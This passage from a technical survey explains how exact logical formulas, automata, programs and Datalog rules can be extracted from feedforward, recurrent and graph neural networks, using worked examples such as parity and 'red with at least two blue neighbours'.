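The two networks agree wherever x + y is at least 0, which includes the whole unit square, and differ where x + y is negative. For x = −1 and y = 0, network A outputs −1 and network B outputs 0. The theorem for integer weights applies only to inputs from the unit cube. With real weights, it extends to any box, because one can rescale the box to the unit cube and the output to the range from 0 to 1.

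The proof assumes that the networks contain no obviously redundant neurons. Every hidden neuron must be positive for some input and zero for another, no two neurons in a layer may compute the same function of that layer's inputs, and each hidden neuron must have at least one nonzero outgoing weight. Under these conditions, Zhang and Bölcskei can also reverse the extraction. They stop before step 3 and keep the layers, with a formula at each neuron, in what they call a substitution graph. A construction algorithm then recovers the original network exactly from this graph, including its weights. The single long formula would not be enough, because networks with different numbers of neurons can produce formulas that differ only in their brackets.

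A derivation from one network to another can pass through steps that are not networks. Zhang and Bölcskei illustrate this with two networks for the larger of x and y, which compute ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) and ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x). Turning one into the other requires the less familiar axiom above, which applies to a formula spread over two layers. The derivation therefore collapses the hidden layer into the output node, rewrites the formula, and expands the result into two layers again. The collapsed node computes the larger of x and y, which no clipped neuron can do alone. Such a neuron would have to increase with x alone where x is larger and with y alone where y is larger, but it has only one nonzero slope.

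Similar theorems hold for rational and real weights, with extra axioms for the division and multiplication connectives. Another version covers inputs restricted to an evenly spaced grid, such as the values that fixed-point arithmetic can represent. With fewer inputs, more networks count as equal, so this version needs additional axioms. On the coarsest grid, which contains only 0 and 1, the additional axiom is x ⊕ x = x, and it makes the two formulas for "at least two" interchangeable.

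### Equal functions and readable formulas

Completeness in the title of the 2026 paper means that whenever two formulas represent the same function, the axioms are enough to derive one from the other. It doesn't mean that the formulas explain anything. The formula from network B contains ten occurrences of variables and the simplified one contains two, but Chang's theorem guarantees only that a derivation between them exists. It gives no useful limit on the derivation's length and no criterion for choosing the shorter formula. Someone who wants a readable formula still has to decide what counts as readable and search for it.

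Derivations can nevertheless make a network smaller. In an example from the same paper, a network has the formula (x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)). Reordering the part after ⊕ gives (x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y), which equals 0, so removing that branch of the network leaves x ⊙ y. Unlike the pruning in MofN, which could change the network's outputs, this removal provably preserves them.

The theorem does not cover networks that almost agree. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights may classify nearly every image alike, but their outputs will hardly ever be identical on every possible input. If they differ at a single point of the cube, no derivation connects them. Showing that two such networks have learned "the same thing" would require a theory of approximate equality, which the axioms do not provide.

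McNaughton's theorem establishes expressive equivalence, and Chang's theorem establishes axiomatic completeness. The extracted formula is sound and complete for one network's inputs and outputs. The substitution graph also preserves the hidden neurons, but it does so by restating each one in logical notation, much as the weighted statements for the MONK's networks copied every connection.

### Checking properties with the formula

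A theorem prover can use a formula that is too long for people to read. Preto and Finger summarised their work on this use in *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification* (July 2026). They translate networks with ReLUs in the hidden layers and a clipped output. To allow rational weights without adding division to the logic, they introduce extra variables and restrict their values with side conditions. For example, the condition Z ↔ ¬Z forces Z to be ½. If W ⊕ W ↔ X and W → Z also hold, then W is half of X. The translated network is a formula for the output together with a set of side conditions, and existing solvers for plain Łukasiewicz logic can work with both.

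They consider networks whose output counts as "yes" if it is at least ½, and encode two questions about them. The first, reachability, is whether any input produces an output of at least a given value. Since c → φ has the value 1 exactly when φ is at least c, this is equivalent to whether certain formulas can all have the value 1 together. The second, robustness, is whether an output above some higher threshold stays at least ½ when every input changes by a small amount. The network is robust if "the new output is at least ½" follows logically from the translation, the threshold and the limits on the change.

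With a threshold of 0.8, the network for x ⊕ y is robust if each input may change by up to 0.1, because the sum falls by at most 0.2 and the output stays at or above 0.6. It is not robust if each input may change by 0.2, because the inputs x = y = 0.4 can both drop to 0.2, which lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.4. This kind of robustness covers every input in the cube, including ones that no user would supply, so a useful network could easily fail the test.

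The workshop paper gives no running times, but it names two obstacles. First, both questions belong to classes of problems for which no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Second, the translation could be enormous, because it starts by listing every linear piece of the network's function together with its region. The basic method goes through every combination of positive and zero hidden neurons, with three cases for the output in each, which makes about three million combinations for 20 hidden neurons and one output. The translation is also exact only if the pieces fit together in a particular way. The method does not guarantee this, although only one of 1,100 randomly generated networks failed the condition in earlier experiments.

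*A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) removes the second obstacle by translating the network neuron by neuron. For a ReLU with a maximum output of 1,000, the translation divides the incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplies the outgoing weights by 1,000, so the number of neurons stays the same. Step 1 of the extraction algorithm would turn this ReLU into about a thousand clipped neurons. The translation then gives each neuron's output its own variable and uses that variable in the next layer, where step 3 would have copied the whole formula.

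The extra variables greatly shorten the description of the sawtooth. Written as a single string, the formula for ten applications of the hat function has length 4¹⁰, over a million. With a new variable for each application, the description takes ten lines, each with five occurrences of variables: y₁ ↔ (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), then y₂ ↔ (y₁ ⊕ y₁) ⊙ ¬(y₁ ⊙ y₁), and so on.

For the general case, Preto and Finger prove that the size of the translation and the time to compute it grow at most polynomially with the size of the network, counting the digits of its weights. They report that, on randomly generated networks, the new method substantially outperformed both the older one and an adaptation of Zhang and Bölcskei's. They acknowledge that people may not be able to interpret large formulas. The theorem applies to exact arithmetic, but their program uses floating-point numbers and approximates the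 results by fractions of limited size. Its formulas may therefore describe a slightly different network, and a robustness proof with little margin would have to allow for the difference.

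## Extracting automata and programs from recurrent networks

The networks in the earlier cases have a fixed number of inputs, but a recurrent network reads a sequence of any length, one symbol at a time. Even with only two symbols, there are infinitely many possible sequences, so no truth table can list them all, and a complete description has to cover sequences longer than anyone has tested.

### Parity as a network and as an automaton

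After each symbol, a recurrent network computes a new hidden state, which is a list of numbers, from the symbol and the previous hidden state. A second function turns the hidden state into an output. One hidden number h is enough for parity, the task of telling whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Start with h = 0, and after each symbol x replace h with

ReLU(h + x) − 2·ReLU(h + x − 1).

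Reading a 0 leaves h unchanged, while reading a 1 switches h from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The network accepts the sequence if h ends above ½.

A finite automaton has finitely many states, one of which is the starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. It accepts a sequence if reading the sequence leaves it in an accepting state. The parity automaton has two states, "even" and "odd". It switches between them when it reads 1, stays where it is when it reads 0, and accepts if it ends in "odd". A set of sequences is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those sequences.

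In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues grouped a network's hidden states into clusters and treated each cluster as one state of an automaton. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), this worked very well on artificial regular languages. The paper also cites Casey's 1996 theorem that if a recurrent network robustly models a regular language, its hidden states must be organised to match the automaton.

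For the parity network, one can prove the match directly. Let "even" be the values of h from 0 to 0.1 and "odd" the values from 0.9 to 1. Reading 0 keeps h in its interval, and reading 1 moves it to the other. Checking these four cases, two intervals with two symbols each, proves that the network computes parity for sequences of every length.

Finding clusters proves much less. Suppose the network has a small leak, so that every new value of h is multiplied by 0.99. On sequences of up to ten symbols, h stays within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so the clusters still look like those of the parity automaton. The network gives the right answer on all sequences of up to 68 symbols, but after a 1 followed by 68 zeros, h has fallen just below ½ and the network wrongly rejects the sequence.

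### Learning an automaton from two kinds of question

In 1987, Dana Angluin described a way to learn automata without looking at hidden states. In her model, exact learning, a learner tries to identify an unknown language by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given sequence belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton misclassifies.

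Angluin's algorithm, L*, needs five membership queries to find the parity automaton:

| Sequence | Accepted? | State |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no | even |
| 0 | no | even |
| 1 | yes | odd |
| 10 | yes | odd |
| 11 | no | even |

The empty sequence and 1 need different states because their answers differ. Each of the other sequences can share a state with one of these two, so L* proposes a two-state automaton, which the teacher confirms. If the automaton had been wrong, the counterexample would have contained a continuation that separates two sequences L* had assigned to the same state, and the next automaton would have had more states.

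*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) traces the algorithm to the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two sequences are in the same class if every continuation gives the same answer after both. By the theorem, a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes, and these classes are the states of its smallest automaton. L* therefore always finishes on a regular language, provided the teacher answers both kinds of query correctly.

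### A partition in place of the equivalence query

A trained network can easily answer membership queries, because one only has to run it. Equivalence queries are harder, since no finite number of runs covers every sequence. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, replace them with an approximate check:

1. Divide the space of hidden states into regions, beginning with a single region. The regions serve as the states of a second automaton, whose transitions come from running the network on one hidden state per region.
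2. Follow this automaton and the one proposed by L* in parallel, pairing each region with a state of the L* automaton.
3. If the network and the L* automaton disagree on a sequence along the way, return the sequence to L* as a counterexample.
4. If one region gets paired with two different L* states, take a continuation that separates those states and run the network on it from the sequences that led to the region. If the L* automaton is wrong about any of the results, return that sequence as a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so split it and start again.
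5. Stop when the parallel search finds no more conflicts.

For the parity network, the method first pairs the single region with "even", for the empty sequence, and then with "odd", for the sequence 1. The network accepts only one of the two sequences, as the L* automaton predicts, so the region causes the conflict. Splitting the region halfway between h = 0 and h = 1 removes the conflict, and the method returns the parity automaton.

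The method would return the same automaton for the leaky network. The cut again lies near ½, and the search follows only one hidden state from each region, so it never reaches 68 zeros. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the two automata can agree with each other and still disagree with the network. To make early mistakes less likely, they supply one accepted and one rejected sequence at the start and make the first split much finer than the later ones. They can guarantee that every counterexample is genuine, so the automaton never has more states than the network's behaviour requires, though it can have too few.

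### Perfect test scores and wrong answers

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, two widely used kinds of recurrent network. On the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages, it recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each time. They then trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. In 36 cases the method finished and returned an automaton for exactly the network's training language. In one case it stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that described the network poorly.

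An older method, which divides the range of each hidden number into equal parts, did much worse on networks of this type. Even with two parts per number, a network with 50 hidden numbers has 2⁵⁰ regions. The resulting automata often had more than 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples correctly. Extraction soon showed that it also accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no such mistakes in 400 seconds. However, the extraction failed to produce an accurate automaton; after three minutes, the proposed one had 134 states and classified the training examples little better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what this network had learned.

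Another pair of networks was trained to recognise balanced parentheses on sequences with up to 11 levels of nesting. Each proposed automaton was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one until it reached eight. At that point the automata agreed with the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training sequences. One of the last counterexamples for the GRU was an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, even though it had classified more than 44,000 training sequences without error.

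### When the extracted automaton is complete

If a network's behaviour is regular and the equivalence check is exact, the extracted automaton completely describes the network's input-output behaviour, though not its individual neurons.

A known limit on the number of states in the network could replace the equivalence query. If two automata with m and n states differ, they differ on some sequence of at most m + n − 2 symbols. So if the proposed automaton has five states and the network is known to behave like one with at most 20, testing both on all binary sequences of up to 23 symbols, about 17 million of them, would show whether they are equivalent. Without special knowledge of the network, the limit is far too high to be useful, since fifty 32-bit hidden numbers allow 2¹⁶⁰⁰ hidden states.

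Training sometimes reduces the number of states in the extracted automaton. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on all parity sequences of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a tree that fitted the training data. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite, and the network then answered correctly on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. They attribute the merging to gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of the training error, which tends to pull together nearby hidden states that require the same outputs from then on. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged met this condition.

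Van Rossem and Saxe also claim that a finite learned automaton must be correct if the training data include all sequences up to the number of states in the task's automaton, which for parity is two. That length is too short, because an automaton that stops counting after the second 1 is right on all sequences of up to two symbols but wrong on 111. The length needed also depends on the size of the learned automaton. By the m + n − 2 rule, their ten-symbol data are enough if the learned automaton has at most ten states.

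No finite automaton can recognise the sequences with equal numbers of a's and b's. The continuation bbb must lead to acceptance after three a's, but not after two or four. Each number of a's therefore needs its own state, so the automaton would need infinitely many states. Nested parentheses cause the same problem, which is why the extracted automata kept growing one nesting level at a time.

A network can do this counting with a single hidden number, adding 1 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. On a computer the count eventually hits a limit, so the behaviour is strictly regular. But a standard 32-bit floating-point number counts exactly to about 17 million, and an automaton would need a state for each value, while a grammar needs only a few rules. Researchers have therefore extended extraction to context-free grammars, which can describe nesting of any depth. Barbot and colleagues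 did this for recurrent networks in 2021 by learning automata that read trees instead of sequences. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) takes the same approach. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to networks whose inputs are real numbers instead of symbols from a finite alphabet.

Exact learning can also produce logical rules. The dissertation *Learning logical concepts* (2025) shows that, for any Boolean function, one can learn a smallest set of Horn rules from which all the function's other Horn rules follow. A Horn rule has the form "if a and b, then c", with no "or" in the conclusion. This is extraction completeness for a restricted language. For the at-least-two neuron, the method gives the rule "if a and b, then the output is on" and the corresponding rules for a and c and for b and c. It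 gives no rule for when the output stays off, because "if the output is on, at least two inputs are on" cannot be written in Horn form.

### Why no general equivalence test exists

No program can always answer equivalence queries for networks with unlimited precision. This follows from the classic result that recurrent networks with rational weights can compute anything a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can, which *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes. A single activation can store a whole stack of bits as the digits of a fraction.

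One can therefore build a network that simulates a given Turing machine, advancing with each input symbol, and accepts once the machine has halted. If the machine never halts, the network rejects every sequence and is equivalent to a one-state automaton. A program that could always decide this equivalence could also decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which Turing proved impossible. When the machine never halts, L* would propose the correct automaton almost immediately, but no general method could confirm that the extraction was complete.

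Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to networks that assign a probability to each sequence, as language models do. They prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent ReLU network and a probabilistic automaton assign the same values, or compute any distance between them. Trying all sequences in order of length will eventually reveal any difference, but no algorithm can confirm agreement in general.

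An approximate comparison is possible if the network's values form a probability distribution. All but finitely many sequences then have negligible probability, so one can decide whether any sequence's probability differs by more than a given amount. But this problem is NP-hard even for sequences up to a fixed length, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in all cases. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that it remains NP-hard for LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision.

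These theorems concern methods that must work for every network. They don't rule out a proof for a particular network, such as the four interval checks for parity.

### From hidden states to Python code

A short program with two variables can sometimes do the work of an automaton with a thousand states. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS, a system that converts small recurrent networks into Python programs in four steps:

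1. **Training.** MIPS searches for the smallest network that solves the task with perfect test accuracy.
2. **Simplification.** It changes the coordinates of the hidden state, which leaves the outputs the same but can make the weights much simpler. It also rounds weights that lie within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. **Discretisation.** It looks for clusters that represent bits, or for evenly spaced points that represent integers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they become 1, 2, 4 and 5.
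4. **Finding formulas.** The network is now a table that gives the next state and the output for each case. MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and inserts them into a Python loop.

For parity, the resulting program has one variable, which flips whenever the input is 1. For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, one for the current digit of the sum and one for the carry. The resulting program uses the method that children learn for adding on paper. Other programs are correct but odd. The one for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result, because the network stored the total that way.

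Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, leaving out any that their networks had failed to learn. They compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest language model, which saw example inputs and outputs and had three attempts at each task. The numbers of tasks were:

| | GPT-4 Turbo solved | GPT-4 Turbo failed |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS solved | 19 | 13 |
| MIPS failed | 11 | 19 |

MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. Parity was among the 13 that only MIPS solved. GPT-4 Turbo's score dates from January 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. Michaud and colleagues meant the comparison to show that the two approaches solve different problems, and they say their benchmark cannot establish that MIPS is better than a language model.

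The paper gives two main reasons why MIPS fails on some tasks. In some networks, noise or curvature distorts the grid of hidden states, so a few entries in the table are wrong and no simple formula fits. This happened when the task was to compute the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers. Other networks, such as those trained to find the most frequent number in a list, store information in continuous variables instead of discrete states, and MIPS cannot represent these variables. MIPS also failed on balanced parentheses and on addition modulo 4 to 8, though it succeeded modulo 3.

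A task counted as solved if the program gave the right answers, even if the network would fail on some inputs. The leaky parity network would probably yield a correct parity program from ten-symbol sequences, and that program would not reveal the network's error at 69 symbols. Michaud and colleagues translated their binary adder program into Dafny, a language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it adds all ten-bit numbers correctly. That proof would cover the network only if someone also proved that the network and the program always agree.

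More recent work extracts programs from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a specially designed transformer, and *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces some components of existing language models with Python code that approximates them.

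## Graph neural networks, modal logic and Datalog

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the users and friendships of a social network. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies the nodes of a graph of any size so, as with sequences, no table can list every input. For the basic kind of GNN, a theorem establishes which properties definable in first-order logic a network can compute, and shows that each of them has a formula in a small logic. The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the formula from a network's weights.

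### Messages between neighbours

Each node starts with a list of numbers, for example a 1 for the colour it has and a 0 for every other colour. In each layer, the network adds up the lists of a node's neighbours and combines the sum with the node's own list, using weights and an activation function. This is called message passing. All nodes share the same weights, so one network works on graphs of any size. After the last layer, a final rule turns each node's list into a yes or no. Information travels one edge per layer, so with L layers a node's answer depends only on nodes at most L edges away.

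First-order logic describes nodes using variables, statements such as Red(x) and E(x, y) ("an edge joins x and y"), and the phrases "for every node" and "there is a node". For example, x lies on a triangle if there are nodes y and z with E(x, y), E(y, z) and E(z, x).

Graded modal logic is a much smaller language. Its formulas start from colours and use "not", "and" and the operator ◇≥k, where ◇≥k φ means that at least k neighbours satisfy φ. "Red with at least two blue neighbours" becomes

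Red ∧ ◇≥2 Blue.

Operators can be nested, so ◇≥1(Red ∧ ◇≥2 Blue) is true of a node with at least one red neighbour that itself has at least two blue neighbours. A formula can reach other nodes only by following edges, and it cannot express that two paths lead to the same node.

### A network for "red with at least two blue neighbours"

Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, turn any formula of graded modal logic into a network by giving each part of the formula its own entry in the node's list. The example needs four entries: r for "red", b for "blue", t for "at least two blue neighbours" and o for the whole formula. At the start, r and b record the node's colour, and t and o are 0. With σ again standing for the ReLU clipped at 1, every layer computes

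- r = σ(old r) and b = σ(old b)
- t = σ(sum of the neighbours' old b − 1)
- o = σ(old r + old t − 1)

Suppose a graph has two red nodes, u and s, and two blue nodes, v and w. Edges join u to v, u to w, and s to v. Two layers are enough:

| Node | Colour | Neighbours | t after layer 1 | o after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | red | v, w | 1 | 1 |
| s | red | v | 0 | 0 |
| v | blue | u, s | 0 | 0 |
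| w | blue | u | 0 | 0 |

Only u satisfies the formula, and only u ends with o = 1. The upper limit of σ is needed because without it, a node with five blue neighbours would have t = 4, and o would be 3 even if the node weren't red. A layer computes negation as σ(1 − old entry). Since formulas contain only colours, "not", "and" and ◇≥k, every formula has a network that computes it. The number of layers depends on the formula but not on the graph.

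### Why graded modal logic is the limit

Barceló and colleagues proved that an aggregate-combine network, their name for the kind described above, can compute a first-order property exactly when graded modal logic can express it. The construction proves that these networks can compute every property the logic can express. They also proved that the networks cannot compute any first-order property outside the logic, such as whether a node lies on a triangle.

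If all the nodes of a triangle and a hexagon are red, each node has two red neighbours, so all the nodes start with the same list and receive the same sum. Their lists therefore stay identical after every layer, and no network can accept the nodes of the triangle while rejecting those of the hexagon.

Following every possible path outwards from a node, and treating each visit to a node as a new node, produces a tree called the unravelling. Nodes with the same unravelling always get the same answer from the network. A theorem by Martin Otto completes the proof, because it implies that any first-order property which never distinguishes such nodes has a formula in graded modal logic. The argument doesn't depend on how the network adds up or combines the lists, so a different activation function would not remove the limit. According to *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence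 of Node Identifiers?* (2026), the limit also holds for monadic second-order logic, which extends first-order logic with variables for sets of nodes.

### Behaviours outside first-order logic

The theorem concerns only networks whose behaviour is definable in first-order logic, and many are not of this kind. Consider a network that gives each node the value

σ(number of blue neighbours − number of green neighbours).

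This is 1 if the node has more blue neighbours than green ones and 0 otherwise. No first-order formula expresses this comparison for graphs of every size. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2021) gives another example, "twice as many neighbours with one label as with another". So some aggregate-combine networks have no equivalent formula in graded modal logic.

The difficulty disappears if the graphs have a maximum size. Suppose, for example, that no node has more than 100 neighbours. A node has more blue neighbours than green ones if, for some k from 1 to 100, at least k neighbours are blue and fewer than k are green. Graded modal logic can express this as 100 alternatives joined by "or". Logicians call such results non-uniform because the formula depends on the size of the graph.

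In *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories*, El Harzli, Grau and colleagues (2026) use fibring, a technique for combining many modal logics in one language, to derive non-uniform results for GNNs, graph attention networks (a GNN variant) and transformer encoders. Neurosymbolic researchers had already adapted fibring to networks by letting the activations of a trained network determine the weights of another network, whose outputs then go back into the original one. El Harzli and colleagues are the first to formally establish the exact correspondence between fibred logics and fibred networks. They hope that fibring will help to interpret what networks have learned, but they describe this as a longer-term goal.

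Another way to restore the match is to restrict the networks. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) shows that aggregate-combine networks with bounded aggregation have the same expressive power as graded modal logic. These networks count neighbours with identical lists only up to a fixed number k. A network with L layers can therefore distinguish only finitely many kinds of node, so in principle one could run it on one example of each kind and write down a complete formula.

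But the number of kinds grows quickly. With two colours, k = 2 and one-way edges, there are 2 × 3² = 18 kinds of node after one layer, because a node has one of two colours and each colour can occur among its neighbours zero times, once, or at least twice. After two layers there are 2 × 3¹⁸, or about 775 million.

For ordinary networks, the theorem doesn't provide even this impractical method. It guarantees that a formula exists if the network's behaviour is first-order definable, but it gives no way to tell from the weights whether it is. Barceló and colleagues list extracting formulas from GNNs as future work.

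### A formula for every network of a class

*A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues, 2024) fills both gaps for one class of networks. Its logic, K#, adds arithmetic to modal logic. The term #φ is the number of neighbours that satisfy φ, and 1φ is 1 if the node itself satisfies φ and 0 if it doesn't. Formulas can compare sums of these terms, each multiplied by a whole number. For example, "more blue neighbours than green ones" is written #Blue ≥ #Green + 1, and ◇≥k φ is written #φ ≥ k.

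The networks in the class add up the neighbours' lists, have integer weights and use the clipped activation σ. The lists start with 0s and 1s, so every weighted sum is an integer, and clipping turns it back into 0 or 1. Each entry is therefore true or false at each node, and it is true exactly when its weighted sum is at least 1. Writing down this inequality for every entry, layer by layer, produces the formula. For the red-and-blue network, leaving out the steps that only copy the colours, the result is

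- T: #Blue − 1 ≥ 1
- Output: 1Red + 1T − 1 ≥ 1

T is true if at least two neighbours are blue, and the output is true if the node is red and T is true. This is the original formula, recovered from the weights alone. The translation takes polynomial time if later inequalities refer to earlier ones by name instead of copying them. Nunn and colleagues also translate every K# formula into a network, so the logic and this class of networks are equally expressive.

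The extracted formula is sound and complete, but it restates the network entry by entry, as the weighted statements did for the MONK's networks. A layer with 100 entries per node becomes 100 inequalities with up to 200 variable terms each. Requiring integer weights is also a severe restriction, because ordinary training produces fractions. With a weight of ½, a single blue neighbour could give an entry the value ½, which is neither true nor false. Nunn and colleagues would like to extend the logic to other activations, such as the unclipped ReLU, but leave open how to do so.

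### Questions a computer can decide

A translation into K# allows a computer to answer questions about a network's behaviour on all graphs. Nunn and colleagues use the example of a network that should recommend users of a social network who have at least one musician among their friends and whose friends include at most one-third tuba players. In K# this is

(#musician ≥ 1) ∧ (#⊤ ≥ 3 × #tubaplayer),

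where ⊤ is true of everyone, so #⊤ is the number of friends. To find out whether the network ever recommends someone who doesn't meet the condition, one joins the network's formula to the negation of this one and asks whether any graph satisfies both. One can check in the same way whether the network recommends everyone who does meet it, or whether two networks always agree.

Nunn and colleagues prove that the satisfiability problem for K# is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can therefore solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the formula's size, though the running time may grow exponentially. For recurrent networks with unlimited precision, by contrast, no algorithm can decide equivalence in general. A GNN with a fixed number of layers can't simulate an arbitrarily long computation, because each answer depends only on nodes within a fixed distance.

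The procedure considers graphs with one-way edges, where A can be B's friend without B being A's. If it finds no violation, none exists in graphs where every friendship is mutual. But when it reports a violation, the graph might contain a one-way friendship, which could never occur on the real site. Nunn and colleagues mention a version of the logic for two-way edges and a tool to run the checks as future work.

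### Global readout and two-variable counting logic

An aggregate-combine network can't compute "red, and some node in the graph is blue", because the blue node may be too far away or not connected. Barceló and colleagues therefore also studied networks with a global readout, in which every layer adds up the lists of all nodes in the graph and gives the total to each node. They trained both kinds to compute this property on chains of nodes, where about 80 per cent of the correct answers were "no". A network with seven layers and no readout classified 89 per cent of the test nodes correctly, while a network with one layer and a readout classified all of them correctly.

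The corresponding logic is FOC2, also written C², which is first-order logic with only two variables and with counting quantifiers such as "there are at least three nodes". For example, it can express that a node x is red and that some node not joined to x has at least two blue neighbours. A readout network can check the second condition by counting the nodes with at least two blue neighbours, first in the whole graph and then among x's neighbours. If the first count is larger, such a node exists.

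D'Avila Garcez and Odense list readout networks and FOC2 among their exact equivalences between classes of networks and logics, and credit the result to Barceló and colleagues. But Barceló and colleagues proved only that every FOC2 formula has a readout network that computes it. The converse is false, since a readout network can compare the numbers of blue and green neighbours, which no first-order formula can do. They left a weaker converse as a "challenging open problem", namely whether FOC2 can define every first-order property that a readout network can compute.

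Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, proved that they are not. Their counterexample is the property that the edges of a directed graph put all its nodes in a strict order, with an edge from each node to every later one. First-order logic can define this with three variables: if edges lead from x to y and from y to z, then one also leads from x to z. For an order of four nodes, the network computes these numbers:

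| Position | Incoming edges | Layer 1 | Layer 2: sum over incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,000 | 111 |

Layer 1 gives a node with n incoming edges the number 10ⁿ. For each node, layer 2 adds up the numbers of the nodes its incoming edges come from. A sum of 111, for example, means that one edge comes from a node with no incoming edges, one from a node with one and one from a node with two. In layer 3, the readout checks that no two nodes have the same number of incoming edges and that every sum consists of the right number of 1s. Both conditions hold exactly when the graph is a strict order.

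Any FOC2 formula has limited depth and counts only up to some fixed number. Hauke and Wałęga show that each formula fails to distinguish some long enough order from some graph that isn't an order. They prove a similar result for undirected graphs, the setting of the original question, by replacing each directed edge with a short path of coloured nodes.

The construction for directed graphs relies on an aggregation function that raises 10 to the number of incoming edges. Barceló and colleagues allow any aggregation function in their definition, so the construction validly answers their question. But it doesn't show that readout networks that only add up lists can compute first-order properties beyond FOC2.

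### Networks that are equivalent to Datalog programs

A knowledge graph stores facts about people, companies or proteins as labelled nodes and edges, and GNNs are often used to predict missing facts. Datalog is a language of if-then rules for such data. Its basic form has no negation, so adding facts never removes a conclusion. Rules extracted from a GNN are sound if, on every dataset, the network predicts every fact they derive, and complete if they derive every fact it predicts.

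In *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) prove that one can always compute a sound and complete Datalog program from the weights of certain networks. These networks combine the neighbours' lists by sum or maximum, and the weights that multiply the lists can't be negative. The constants added to the sums can be negative, and ReLUs are allowed.

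To see what such a program can reveal, replace σ with an ordinary ReLU in the red-and-blue network, and accept a node if o is at least 1. A node with n blue neighbours now gets t = n − 1, if n is at least 1, and then o = r + n − 2, if this is positive. The equivalent program has two rules:

- accept(x) if red(x) and x has edges to two different blue nodes
- accept(x) if x has edges to three different blue nodes

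The extra rule is a side effect of removing the upper limit, and someone who tested the network only on nodes with few neighbours would miss it.

A sum can include any number of neighbours, but a Datalog rule mentions only a fixed number of nodes. Without negative weights, however, adding a neighbour never lowers the output, so if three blue neighbours are enough for a prediction, a fourth doesn't change it. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that a fixed number is always enough, even with several layers. Their algorithm for computing the program searches a potentially infinite set of activation values and is guaranteed to terminate. They present it as a starting point for practical extraction methods.

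For networks that use only the maximum, the rules never need to require that two nodes are different, because the maximum doesn't depend on how many neighbours share a value. Tena Cucala and colleagues also identify a class of Datalog programs that each have an equivalent network of this type, so the match between networks and programs is exact. In earlier tests, such networks performed about as well as other recent methods at completing knowledge graphs. However, they can't compute "has no green neighbour", for example, because adding a green neighbour can never change their answer from yes to no.

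### Accurate networks without a single sound rule

In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) looked for rules in R-GCNs, one of the most popular types of GNN for knowledge graphs. An R-GCN adds up the lists of each node's neighbours and can have negative weights. Each kind of fact the network predicts has its own output entry, called a channel, and some channels may be monotonic even if the whole network isn't. A channel is "safe" if its value depends only on non-negative weights in all layers, so adding facts can never lower it.

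For safe channels, a few small tests can prove that a rule holds for every possible dataset. Each test runs the network on a dataset that contains only the facts in the rule's "if" part. If the network predicts the conclusion there, it will also predict it in any larger dataset that contains those facts. The tests must cover every way the rule's variables can stand for the same node. For example, suppose the rule's "if" part should be "red(x) and x has edges to two different blue nodes", but the word "different" is missing. One test then uses a single blue node in both roles. The network does not predict the conclusion for x in that test, so the rule is unsound.

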